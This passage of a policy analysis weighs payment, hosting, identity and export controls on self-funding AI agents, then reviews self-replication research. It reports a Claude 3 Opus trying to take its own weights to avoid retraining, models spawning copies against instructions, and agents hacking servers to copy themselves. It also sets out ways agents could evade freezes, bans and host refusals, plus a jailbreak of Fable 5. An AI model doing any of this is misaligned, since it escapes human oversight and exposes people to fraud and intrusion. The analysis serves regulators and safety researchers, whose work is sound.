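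The break-even condition constrains only an agent that nobody subsidizes. An operator willing to pay 6 cents a day can run a maximizing agent at a loss for years.

### The model as a chokepoint

In the study by Chen and colleagues, model access made up between 58 and 99.9 per cent of agents' spending on research questions. The model's supplier therefore usually saw most of an agent's spending, while data sellers saw only a small part of it.

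For an automaton, that supplier is Conway Cloud, which mostly offers closed models such as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. If Anthropic learned that an automaton was defrauding people, it could demand that Conway Cloud stop serving the agent, or end Conway Cloud's access to Claude altogether. The agent would then be unable to buy access to Claude, even if it still had money in its wallet.

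Conway Cloud also offers Kimi K2.5, which is open-weight. If Moonshot AI closed its own service to the agent, another host could supply the same model, and Qu and colleagues list services that already sell model access for cryptocurrency. The agent could also rent a server and load the weights itself. Moonshot would then have no part in keeping the agent running, and it would be up to the company renting out the server to refuse the agent, if it checked its customers. An operator can change where the model is hosted by editing the settings, and Automaton already switches models by itself when it runs low on money.

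### Freezing a stablecoin

Qu and colleagues note that nobody can disable a cryptocurrency wallet itself. But most of what agents keep in their wallets is a stablecoin, and the software that records who owns the coins lets the issuing company block an address. Coins at a blocked address cannot move, whichever model the agent runs on.

Circle, an American company, has most of this power over payments between machines. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026) traced $52.7 million that had passed through x402, the most widely used payment protocol for agents, and found that 99.6 per cent of it was in USDC, Circle's stablecoin.

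Circle freezes coins only when legal process compels it to, according to ICIJ's *Crypto giant Circle rebuffed efforts to help scam victims, police say*. Its larger rival Tether grants some police requests without a court order. Tether says it has helped freeze about $4.7 billion, while Circle has at least 119 million USDC frozen. Stablecoin transfers take seconds, and a detective told ICIJ that in some cases the court order against Circle came too late.

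In the United States, the GENIUS Act will require stablecoin issuers to be able to block and freeze unlawful transactions and to obey court orders. The Act and the main rules of the OCC, a banking regulator, take effect on 18 January 2027 (*OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework*, 2026). The rules on money laundering and sanctions are still to come. According to Sullivan & Cromwell (2026), the Treasury's proposal would extend the duty to wallets that have never dealt with the issuer directly, which would include the wallet of an agent whose customers pay it in USDC. An order would have to identify the coin or wallet with "reasonable particularity" (WilmerHale, *Treasury Announces Proposed Rule to Implement the GENIUS Act's Requirements*, 2026).

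Freezes also affect people who have done nothing wrong. AMLBot's *Circle Froze 16 Business Hot Wallets* describes how a sealed civil case in New York led to a freeze that included a bridge, a program that moves funds between blockchains for many users. EMM Legal's *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?* warns that Tether also freezes funds based on its own risk analysis, so a legitimate fund or company can lose access because its address is too closely linked to a suspicious one.

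An agent can avoid a freeze by moving its money first, spreading it over many addresses, or holding a cryptocurrency that has no issuer. Such currencies fluctuate in value, however, and most sellers on x402 want USDC.

A freeze could therefore work well against an agent that a court has already linked to a fraud, but at present it does nothing against one that merely has an unlimited goal, because having such a goal is not unlawful. If a legislature made it an offence to run an agent without a spending cap, courts could order freezes for that too, but someone would first have to identify the addresses of uncapped agents.

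### Exchanges

An exchange swaps cryptocurrency for money in a bank. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) summarises American guidance from 2013 that treats exchangers as money transmitters, but not people who only hold or spend cryptocurrency. An exchange therefore has to identify its customers, while the owner of a wallet can stay anonymous. Exchanges can also block an account on their own initiative, which carries the same risk to innocent customers as a freeze.

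Some exchanges now offer products for AI agents. In June, Riley (2026) reported on one in *Coinbase for Agents lets AI assistants trade crypto and move money*. An agent that trades on a known customer's account is easier to trace than one with only a wallet.

An agent can buy servers and model access directly with cryptocurrency, so it never has to cash out through an exchange. Its operator usually needs an exchange to collect the profit. Qu and colleagues expect early self-funding agents to share a wallet with their developer or to pay the developer a kind of tax, and those payments leave a public trail towards an exchange. There is no such trail when someone launches an agent as an experiment and wants no money back, or when a helper cashes out for the operator.

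### Payments inside a web request

x402 takes its name from an error code, 402 ("Payment Required"), that the designers of the web reserved and hardly anyone used. A program asks a website for something, such as a page of market data, and the site replies with the code and a price. The program sends the request again with a signed authorisation to pay. A company called a facilitator checks the signature, submits the payment to the blockchain and pays the network fee.

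The protocol does not require anyone to identify who is responsible for a payment. A facilitator could refuse particular addresses, and so could Coinbase, which controls the network that carries much of the traffic, as TFTC points out. But neither can easily tell which addresses belong to agents, because a scheduled script leaves the same record. After Hodge removed payments that looked like self-dealing or bulk transfers, $25.6 million remained, of which only 0.6 to 7.5 per cent, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million, appeared to come from agents. OpenZeppelin (2026) quotes an industry estimate of more than $73 million in payments by AI agents over a similar period, which seems far too high if Hodge is right. Hodge's stricter test may undercount, since it excludes agents that keep paying one seller a fixed price.

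The average x402 payment is about 26 cents, so a typical payment would never trigger an alarm set at $10,000. An alarm based on the number of payments would go off constantly, mostly because of ordinary scripts, and blocking their payments would harm businesses that don't use agents. An agent that one facilitator refuses can try another, or pay a willing seller directly.

Control of x402 would affect little money at present. Hodge puts the agents' traffic at between $5,000 and $11,000 a month. But *AI agents are learning to spend money. Who will handle the payments?* (Adebayo, 2026) cites an estimate by the consulting firm McKinsey that agents will handle $3 trillion to $5 trillion of consumer purchases by 2030. Payment companies are now setting the rules that would apply if even a small part of that spending arrives.

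### Cards for agents

Card companies build agent payments around a known customer. Visa has a tool in beta that lets agents pay by card from a command line, and Dune reports that more than 20 European banks are piloting it. Google's AP2 adds a way to verify that a user authorised an agent's purchase. A bank can decline any payment on a card it issued, whichever model made the payment.

Payment controls could enforce a limit that the operator cannot delete. If a bank limits an agent's card to $200 a month, it will decline any charge that exceeds the limit, even if the operator has removed every limit from the scaffold and every refusal from the weights. At present the cardholder usually chooses the limit, and no law seems to require one for agents. A card limit also restricts only spending, so an agent that sells phone cases can keep taking orders and accumulating income as long as its monthly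 costs stay under $200.

Fees are the main burden on honest users. According to OpenZeppelin, card fees make payments below about 30 cents uneconomic, and the average x402 payment is smaller than that. If a bank refuses an agent, the agent can pay in stablecoins or use the card of someone the bank trusts.

### Accounts, bans and domain names

Most ways of earning money online require an account. Masumori and colleagues found that phone verification, unreliable logins and CAPTCHAs (picture puzzles meant to stop bots) kept their agents out of many services, so the researchers created accounts for them. Banks and exchanges have a legal duty to identify customers, but most other sites set their own rules. Stricter checks also turn away people who have no phone or identity document, or who don't want to share their details. Agents can still get past the checks if a human helps them, as the researchers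 did.

A platform can also ban agents. *AI Agents Can Already Pay in Crypto* (Daodu, 2026) reports that Amazon and JPMorgan block agents that could already pay. A ban works when the site recognises the agent, but it also stops people from using an assistant for ordinary tasks such as reordering printer ink. An agent that works through an ordinary browser on its owner's account is harder to recognise, and an agent blocked by a large shop can try a smaller one.

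An agent that runs its own shop needs a domain name, and the registrar that sold the name can suspend it. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates domain names, requires registrars to collect contact details and to act on evidence of phishing or malware, but it does not require them to act against a shop just because it never stops selling. A mistaken suspension can take a legitimate company's website and email offline. An agent whose name is suspended can buy another or sell through a marketplace that supplies the web address.

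Qu and colleagues argue that centralised controls affect how common self-funding agents are, not whether they exist, and that even a few such agents could do serious damage, as early computer viruses did. That is a good reason not to rely on payment and account controls alone. But a law that made harmful agents rare would still achieve a lot, and the OpenLife agents needed human help even with obstacles that no legislature had designed to stop them. According to its log, Kai got accounts on several job sites and still earned nothing, which suggests that the obstacles were not the whole problem.

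### Identifiers for agents

Many of these controls would work better if a bank or website could tell when it was dealing with an agent and who was behind it. Automaton registers each agent under ERC-8004, a public standard for agent identities on a blockchain. The entry shows that the same wallet is acting today as last month, but it does not reliably show who owns the wallet, because the registry does not verify claims of ownership. Registration is also voluntary, and Hodge found that most participants do not register. An agent with a bad record can generate a new wallet for free and start again.

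An identifier would be useful only if its issuer checked who owned the agent, as in the algorithmic corporation that Arbel and colleagues propose, and if sellers refused agents without an identifier. Daodu describes a small Boston company that hopes to persuade sites such as Amazon to admit agents that can show whom they work for. Honest operators would have a reason to sign up because more shops would admit their agents. The system would burden hobbyists, who would have to register before trying anything, and anyone with a good reason to keep a purchase private.

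### Proof of personhood

Sites could instead ask people for a proof of personhood, a credential showing that its holder is a real and unique person. The World project, co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, issues one after photographing a person's irises. If each person can have only one credential, an operator needs a thousand people to open separate accounts for a thousand agents.

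The main objection is privacy. Someone has to scan a person's iris or check their passport before issuing the credential, and a person cannot change a leaked iris scan as they could a password. If every site demanded the same credential, its issuer might also be able to track people from site to site, which would endanger dissidents and whistleblowers.

Cryptography can solve part of this problem. As Allen and colleagues explain, a zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that they know a secret without disclosing it. A site could therefore confirm that a visitor holds a valid credential without learning anything else about them. The visitor would still have to trust the issuer at the start. And if the proof hides the holder's identity, a victim of fraud cannot use it to find an agent's operator. An issuer could keep a sealed list of names for the courts to open, but a hacker or a government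 could get hold of it.

A credential also doesn't prove that a person is at the keyboard, because its holder can pass it to an agent. Holders would need to be able to do this for agents to shop on their behalf. A credential therefore does more to limit how many accounts one operator can open than to limit what an agent does with a single account.

A legislature could use the credentials to cap the total that one person's agents spend, for example at $1,000 a day. If four payment companies each applied the cap separately, the agents could spend $4,000 a day. To prevent this, the companies would have to pool their records, which would show much of what that person buys.

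## The June 2026 export order and control of rented computing power

An agent that can cover its own expenses still needs a machine to run on. The strongest models need more hardware than most people own, so operators usually rent it or buy access from a company that already runs the model. In June 2026 the US government acted against one such company under export law, which restricts the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreign countries and foreign people.

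### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released a new model in two versions on 9 June. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners, for defending software. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), a government letter arrived at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. The Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person could use either model. The requirement also covered foreign persons inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff.

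The order took effect immediately. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*, call the order the first US export control on an AI model rather than on the chips used to train it.

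Researchers at Amazon found prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software flaws. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that the workaround opened up the full hacking ability of Anthropic's more advanced model, Mythos. Anthropic replied that the workaround exposed nothing unique to Mythos, and that several weaker models found the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot AI's open-weight series. If Anthropic is right, the order withheld a capability that people could already get by downloading a free model. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but it named the models it tested, so others can repeat the comparison.

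On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic had also promised the government earlier access to future models for testing.

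*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) takes the reversal as a sign that such a restriction is hard to sustain while similar abilities are available elsewhere. That may be part of the explanation, but the government also got a new filter and a set of promises during those eighteen days, so it may have lifted the order because the order had worked.

### The release of GLM-5.2

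Z.ai opened GLM-5.2 the next day, 13 June, but only to subscribers of its programming service. According to Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*, it published the weights on 16 June under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and redistribute them. The model page from the chip company NVIDIA (2026) also gives 16 June. Graylin and Rosenwasser, who describe the open release as Z.ai's reply, date it to 13 June, three days too early. Until it published the weights, Z.ai could still have withdrawn GLM-5.2 as completely as Anthropic withdrew Fable 5.

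The order did not cause Z.ai to build GLM-5.2, and probably did not cause the launch either. A group of subscribers had already been testing the model for a couple of days, according to 凤凰网's *Fable 5突遭下架，GLM-5.2全量开放* (2026), a Chinese news report from 14 June. However, launching on a Saturday was unusual, and Lambert (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*, saw it as a chance for Z.ai to benefit from resentment towards Anthropic.

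### What a government can switch off

The order worked on Fable 5 because Anthropic controlled access to every copy. One letter to Anthropic cut off hundreds of millions of people from the model within hours. The government could also get the model's safeguards changed before it came back. After 16 June, nobody could have withdrawn the downloaded copies of GLM-5.2 or forced changes to their safeguards.

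The order was also blunt. It was aimed at foreigners but cut off Americans too, because Anthropic could not tell them apart. A rule about agents would run into the same difficulty. Suppose a government ordered closed providers to immediately cut off every agent without a spending cap. The cap is a setting in software on the customer's machine, which the provider cannot see, so the provider would have to take customers' word for it or cut off all of them until it could check. Given a few months' notice, a provider could enforce its own cap by limiting how much model use it sells to each account. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig similarly advises companies to prepare for nationality rules by considering controls that establish who their users are.

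The suspension also gave customers a reason to look for other models. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Axios during the suspension that Chinese models, especially the open ones, would be an attractive back-up for some uses (Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026)). Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2 per cent of traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, in late 2024 to a majority in 2026. The order lasted less than three weeks, so most of that rise must have other causes, such as price. There seems to be no count of customers who switched because of the order.

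The Chinese government could have stopped GLM-5.2 before publication, and it could stop the next such model. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) notes that Xi Jinping, in a July speech, called both for encouraging open source and for keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster thinks Beijing has not yet decided how to balance the two.

### Published weights in export law

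American export rules had treated published weights as a separate case before the Fable order. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a rule on advanced chips and AI models. It created a control category, 4E091, for the weights of certain closed models. *The open weight paradox* points out that the rule excluded models with public weights. A company would thus have needed a licence to send a controlled model to a customer abroad, but not to publish the same model's weights.

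Public downloads of model weights are hard to license because an export licence depends on who receives the goods, and a public download has no list of recipients. A government would have to make the developer identify everyone who wanted the file. Just Security objects that such checks would destroy open access, which is the point of an open release, and do little about domestic misuse. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) says it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing scheme should include free-speech protections regardless.

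The Trump administration said early in 2025 that it would replace the rule. Malay Mail (2026) reported in June that the administration had published no replacement and was not enforcing the original. The administration's newer framework for reviewing advanced models before release also does not restrict open models once their weights are published. The unpublished text says so explicitly, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

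### Hosts, repositories and rented chips

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) accepts that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. Khawam argues that export controls can still work after that, but only at the right chokepoints. For an agent built on a published model, the possible chokepoints are the repository that supplies the weights, the company that hosts the model and the company that rents out chips.

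The repository is the weakest of the three. GLM-5.2 is a 1.51-terabyte file, which takes about three hours and 20 minutes to download over a connection of one gigabit per second. Commerce acted three days after Anthropic released Fable 5. If a repository had removed GLM-5.2 after three days, one person could already have downloaded about twenty copies at that speed, and the licence would have allowed that person to pass them on.

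A model host can read its customers' text and cut them off, much as a closed provider can. A company that only rents out chips knows who pays, how many chips they use and for how long, but normally not which model they run or what it is doing. It cannot look for unlimited goals, but it can find out who its customer is and end the rental.

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a know-your-customer rule for American cloud companies, similar to the rules for banks. The companies and their foreign resellers would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when one of them trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The rule never took effect.

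Even if it had been in force, the rule would have missed most of the agents discussed here. It applied to foreign customers, so someone in California could have rented chips as before. Its reporting requirement covered training, but an operator who downloads a finished model doesn't train one. A rule meant for agents would have to cover domestic customers, the running of models, and companies such as Conway Cloud, which rents servers to any agent with a funded wallet.

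Identification alone does not limit an agent, so a legislature could also require that any rental used by an unattended agent end after 30 days unless an identified person renews it. The operator could not remove this limit, and abandoned agents would stop within a month. But an operator who wanted a maximizing agent would renew the rental, and a customer could avoid the rule by describing the agent as an ordinary website.

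### Liability for hosts

American officials have discussed stronger duties for hosts, though their concern was China rather than agents. In 2025 the White House considered an executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). The Commerce Department also considered putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which would have barred American access to them without a licence.

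None of this had become law by late November 2026. Lawfare reported that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations had warned the government against broad restrictions on open models. The administration was then considering a milder rule that would require companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models (AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026)).

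Making hosts liable would help when operators are judgment-proof, because a host usually has the assets to pay for damage and the means to prevent some of it. However, the 2025 plan would have done little about agents, because it concerned security breaches, and an agent can cheat its customers without breaching anyone's security. The plan also applied only to Chinese models. AsiaOne lists American open-weight models from Meta, Nvidia and Reflection AI, and an operator could have moved an agent to one of those by changing a setting.

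A model's origin is not always clear. Cursor, an American programming tool, built its Composer 2 model on a version of the Chinese model Kimi. Thomson Reuters says it substantially retrained the Chinese Qwen model it uses. A law would have to define how much retraining makes a Chinese model American.

A legislature could go further and make hosts liable for all the harm that agents on their machines cause. The OpenClaw agent that costs 6 cents a day to run on DeepSeek V4-Pro brings its host about $22 a year. Even if all of that were profit, the host would lose money on average if the agent had more than about a 1 in 460,000 chance each year of causing $10 million of harm. No host could be that sure about a stranger's agent, so it would have to demand a spending cap, charge far more or refuse all unattended agents, including the harmless ones. Limiting hosts' liability, or giving a defence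 to those that had checked the customer and enforced a spending cap, would give them a reason to take precautions without driving them out of the business.

### How many chips a model needs

All these duties depend on the operator having to rent. Whether that is so can be estimated from the size of the model. If a model has P billion parameters, each stored in b bytes, and a chip holds M gigabytes, the weights alone need

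N = P × b ÷ M

chips, rounded up. Willison gives GLM-5.2's size as 753 billion parameters. (Other descriptions give 744 billion, which leads to the same number of chips.) Z.ai published them at two bytes each, as SemiAnalysis lists, which accounts for the 1.51 terabytes. An operator can round the numbers to one byte or half a byte to save space, usually at some cost in quality. A common kind of data-centre chip holds 80 gigabytes.

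| Model | Bytes per parameter | Memory for the weights | Chips of 80 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (753 billion parameters) | 2 | 1,506 GB | 19 |
| GLM-5.2 | 1 | 753 GB | 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | ½ | 377 GB | 5 |
| A Qwen model with 27 billion parameters | 2 | 54 GB | 1 |
| The same Qwen model | ½ | 13.5 GB | 1, or a good laptop |

The agent's session record takes up further memory, so the real numbers for long sessions are higher.

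Few individuals own ten such chips. Renting them at $3 per chip-hour costs $30 an hour, or $720 a day. Hosts can charge much less because many customers share the same chips. The operator of an OpenClaw agent that uses 4.8 million tokens a day would pay about $2.20 a day for GLM-5.2 at the UK AI Security Institute's price of $46 per 100 million tokens. If every host refused this operator, renting chips to keep the agent on GLM-5.2 at one byte per parameter would cost about 330 times as much, and the operator would still need to find someone willing to rent them out. Refusal by hosts is a serious obstacle for a model of this size if they all refuse.

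A slower method gets around this. GLM-5.2 uses only about 40 billion of its parameters for each token. The rest must be available but can sit in ordinary computer memory, which is cheaper and slower than the memory on these chips. At half a byte each, 40 billion parameters take up 20 gigabytes, so a machine that reads 200 gigabytes a second from memory could produce at most 10 tokens a second, or 864,000 a day. An OpenClaw agent that starts a fresh session at each wake-up uses no more than 240,000 a day. A single workstation with about 400 gigabytes of memory might therefore be enough for an agent that can work slowly, though not for one that has to react to a market in seconds or run as a hundred copies.

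The table also shows that a know-your-customer rule based on the number of chips is hard to write. A rule for customers who rent eight or more would cover someone running GLM-5.2 at one byte per parameter but miss someone running it at half a byte. Lowering the threshold to five would cover both, but also many more start-ups and university groups. To cover the Qwen model, the rule would have to apply to everyone who rents even one chip, and it would still miss an operator with a suitable laptop.

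### When smaller models catch up

Control of computing power works only while the models that can do serious harm are too big to run at home, and that may not last. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes how developers now improve models through better design and more efficient methods as well as more computing power, which makes AI available on more kinds of device. In a November post, Willison (2026) reported running a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters on a laptop.

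How long the chokepoint lasts depends on how fast small models improve. GLM-5.2 is about 28 times as large as that Qwen model, a difference of about 4.8 halvings. If the size needed for a given ability halved every year, a model with 27 billion parameters would match GLM-5.2 after 4.8 years, or after 2.4 years if it halved every six months. These rates are only illustrations, and progress on exam questions may be faster than progress on running an agent for weeks.

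By then the largest open-weight models would be stronger and would probably need rented chips, so hosts could still control the use of those models. But a better model makes a given fraud or break-in harder only if defenders use it to protect themselves. Computing controls can therefore delay the spread of an ability to people with ordinary hardware, but they cannot prevent it.

Nobody seems to have measured how large a model a maximizing agent needs. Agents on much larger models than the laptop's have mostly failed to cover their own costs, so an agent run at home today would probably depend on its owner's money. Owners who already have the hardware pay only for electricity.

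### Foreign hosts and private hardware

If American hosts refuse an operator, it can use one abroad. Tech Policy Press' *AI export controls need a touchup not an overhaul* warns that broad export restrictions lead companies to move between jurisdictions and make it harder to see where models go. Strict rules for hosts could have the same effects.

Foreign hosts need chips too, and many of the best are American designs. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, argues that controls on chips and the parts around them delay rivals and raise their costs even when they do not stop them. In principle, the United States could sell chips abroad on condition that buyers identify their own customers. It would have to enforce that condition, though, and Commerce is not enforcing the chip rule it already has. The condition would also not bind hosts that use Chinese chips. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that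 Beijing discouraged its laboratories from buying Nvidia's H200 to build demand for Chinese chips, even though the H200 was better than the Chinese chips available to them.

A more promising reply is that a foreign host needs to be paid. If it takes card payments, it depends on banks, and a government could press those banks to stop serving hosts that don't check their customers. Such hosts might switch to stablecoins, but a court could order those frozen.

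Private hardware is a bigger enforcement problem for small models than for large ones. Anyone who owns ten data-centre chips is probably a company or a university, which the police can find and a court can fine, so laws on how models are used can still be enforced where rental checks do not apply. A person running a small model on a laptop is as hard to find as any other private computer user. Export controls on chips do not help here because they do not stop an American from buying a chip in the United States.

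### The burden on ordinary customers

Most people who would have to identify themselves have done nothing wrong. Airbnb runs its Chinese models through approved American providers, and AsiaOne reports that American companies choose such models because they are cheap and good enough. An identity check at the start of a contract changes little for a company that already pays by invoice. It is more of a burden for a student without a credit card, a small host that has to build a checking system, or a journalist who doesn't want a record linking their name to a research tool.

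A rule could reduce this burden by requiring identification only above a certain amount of computing, but it would then exempt every agent running on a small model. A legislature could accept that gap today, when such agents achieve little, but it would have to keep lowering the threshold to stop the exemption from covering more capable agents every year. Companies that rent out chips can also check customers' identities without reading their text or knowing what they compute, just as a phone company can know its subscribers without listening to their calls.

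MacCarthy (2026), in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, prefers mandatory safety testing for all models, whichever country they come from. Operators could then not escape the rules by choosing an American model, as they could under the 2025 plan. If a published model failed the tests, the government could forbid commercial hosts to offer it, and companies with a reputation to protect would probably stop using it. But the tests would not cover the goal an operator gives the model, so hosts would need a separate duty to limit the agents themselves.

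## Palisade's replication experiment and the limits of shutting copies down

A host that ends a rental stops an agent only if no copy of the agent is running elsewhere. In autonomous replication, an agent sets up working copies of itself on other machines without human help. In May 2026 Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, published an experiment in which open-weight models did this by copying their own weights.

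### Three further machines in 2 hours 41 minutes

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) began each run with a single instruction to an AI agent to take over a test server and set up a working copy there. They had deliberately given each server one weakness. The agent worked without human help, and a run succeeded if the copied model answered a request while running on the new server.

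| Model | Chips needed | Runs, leaving out refusals | Successful runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 1 | 48 | 16 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | 2 | 47 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-35B (open-weight) | 1 | 31 | 4 | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (closed) | | 36 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 (closed) | | 36 | 12 | 33% |

Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of its 124 attempts, and the table excludes those. This is the right way to count for open-weight models, since anyone who wants such an agent can first remove the model's refusal behavior. The closed models could not copy themselves because they have no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B instead. Its weights are a much larger file than Qwen3.6-27B's, so GPT-5.4 had a harder task than Qwen3.6-27B, and their equal scores don't show equal skill.

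The team also let Qwen3.6-27B keep copying itself from one machine to the next. It started on a rented machine in Canada, and its copies took over machines in the United States, Finland and India, each passing the original instruction to the next. The chain reached all three in 2 hours and 41 minutes, and then the team stopped it.

One chain shows that this can happen but not how often. In a separate series, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19 per cent of runs at the first step, 9 per cent at the second and 6 per cent at the third. If each copy had only one attempt, all three steps would succeed about once in a thousand tries. But a copy can try again, and many of the failures look fixable. Qwen3.5-122B gained full control of the server in 30 of its 47 runs, and Air and colleagues attribute the later failures mostly to transfers that timed out and session records that grew too long for the model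 to read.

The servers were easy targets. They had none of the firewalls or intrusion alarms that companies use, nobody was defending them, and it was unusually simple to get from the website to the rest of the machine. The agents didn't have to look for a victim, because the instruction named one, and every server had the expensive chips the model needed. Air and colleagues think finding vulnerable machines with such chips would probably be the main bottleneck outside the laboratory. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes an expert who compared the test environments to "soft jelly". The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face two months later got past a real company's defences, but the company noticed and stopped them.

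### Earlier tests

In July 2023, before the models that can do this existed, METR proposed studying whether agents could acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to new obstacles. Pan, Dai and colleagues later tested only the copying, in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025). Air and colleagues report that an open-weight Qwen model with 32 billion weights succeeded in 70 per cent of runs when it already had access to the target machine.

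RepliBench, which the UK AI Security Institute published in 2025, divides replication into obtaining resources, getting weights out of a developer's systems, installing them elsewhere, and staying in operation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more than half the time on 15 of 20 groups of tasks, but a pass required only one success in ten attempts, so a model with a 7 per cent chance of success on each attempt would pass slightly more than half the time. RepliBench also scores each task separately, so a good result does not show that a model could do them all in a row. Palisade's experiment combined the break-in and the copying, then had the copies repeat both.

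### Whether an agent would try

These tests measure ability, and an agent that can replicate may never try. The institute has reported no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, though success on its replication tests rose from 5 to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025. Researchers have provoked attempts in experiments. In one that Air and colleagues cite, Claude 3 Opus tried to take its own weights in 35 to 80 per cent of trials after training on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Without those documents, the rate was 0.5 per cent.

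In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested models under a more ordinary kind of pressure. They put 21 models in charge of an overloaded online service, where the agent could relieve the load by starting more copies of itself, though nobody told it to. Claude Sonnet 4 started two extra copies in each of ten trials, which was enough. Qwen2.5-72B started 6.6 on average, and more than it needed every time. More than half of the models showed a marked tendency to start too many.

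The paper calls this uncontrolled self-replication, which is too strong. The copies stayed on the cluster the agent was supposed to manage, and adding copies is what an engineer would do about an overloaded service. It is closer to overspending than to escape. But one result should worry anyone who relies on written limits. When the instructions forbade the use of further resources, o4-mini made copies in 20 per cent of trials instead of 90, while Claude Sonnet 4, so frugal before, still made them in every trial. (The instructions conflicted, since the agent still had to fix the overload.)

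Whether an open-weight agent is inclined to copy itself matters less, because its operator can tell it to, as Palisade did. The experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more concerned about criminals using agents to automate known techniques than about an AI getting out of control by itself. An operator may also want copies for a lawful reason, such as serving more customers, and Conway's Automaton has a built-in function for funding a "child".

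### What published weights change

METR returned to the subject in November 2024 with its rogue replication threat model. As Air and colleagues summarise it, METR treats agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct threat, though Anthropic and OpenAI have since removed the ability to replicate from the conditions in their release rules.

A maximizing agent needs a model, machines to run it on, and a way to survive attempts to remove it. If it is built on an open-weight model, it doesn't first have to steal the weights from a company that guards them, as an agent built on a closed model would. In some of Palisade's runs, the agent worked out that its weights were publicly available and downloaded them from Hugging Face instead of copying them from its own machine, though nobody had suggested this.

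An agent can also replicate without copying any model weights, and METR's 2023 proposal did not require it to copy them. An agent like OpenClaw consists of free software and some text files, and a copy of those files on another machine can keep using a model that somebody else hosts. Such copies take seconds to make, but they all depend on the host, which could cut them off together if it recognised them. A copy that carries its own weights is slow to make, but only the owner of the machine it runs on has control over it.

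*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) concludes that if a dangerous model's weights are public and the model is small enough to run on a group of chips that nobody monitors, preventing its use could become "effectively impossible". Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, therefore wants governments to prevent such models from being trained. The argument concerns models that could cause a catastrophe or help build another model that could. Barnett accepts that other replicating agents might spread widely without doing large-scale harm.

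Replication also makes the law on use harder to enforce. A court can order an operator to stop an agent, but even an operator who wants to obey may not know where the copies are. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a "shadow population" of agents that an organisation believes it has retired. Their actions remain attributable to the organisation, so a victim may still have someone to sue, but the lawsuit would not shut down the agents.

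### Copies started and copies removed

Nobody has to find every copy at once for a population of agents to die out. Qu and colleagues state the condition for survival as

λ_spawn > λ_takedown

where the first rate is how fast new working copies appear and the second is how fast others remove them. Suppose that each running copy starts s new ones a day and that a copy lasts 1/r days on average before someone removes it. Then N copies become, on average,

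N · e^((s − r)t)

after t days. The two sets of rates below are invented and differ only in how easily the agent finds somewhere to go.

| | Few available machines | More available machines |
|---|---|---|
| Each copy starts a new one | every 20 days (s = 0.05) | every 5 days (s = 0.2) |
| Average time before removal | 10 days (r = 0.1) | 10 days (r = 0.1) |
| Copies at the start | 100 | 100 |
| After 30 days | 22 | about 2,000 |
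| After 60 days | 5 | about 40,000 |
| After 90 days | 1 | about 810,000 |

In the first case, a copy starts an average of 0.5 new copies before somebody removes it, and in the second it starts two. As with an infectious disease, the population grows if that number is above one. To reverse the growth in the second case, defenders would have to find copies in under five days instead of ten, or fix more than half of the weaknesses that let the agent in. Chance also matters while there are few copies. In the second case, a population that starts from a single copy has a 50% chance of dying out, because someone may find that copy before it reproduces.

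Air and colleagues point out that one replication takes 30 to 60 minutes, while companies take a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion. The replication time leaves out the search for a new machine, which they expect to be the bottleneck. An agent that needed a month to find each new victim would spread slowly even if the copying took only an hour.

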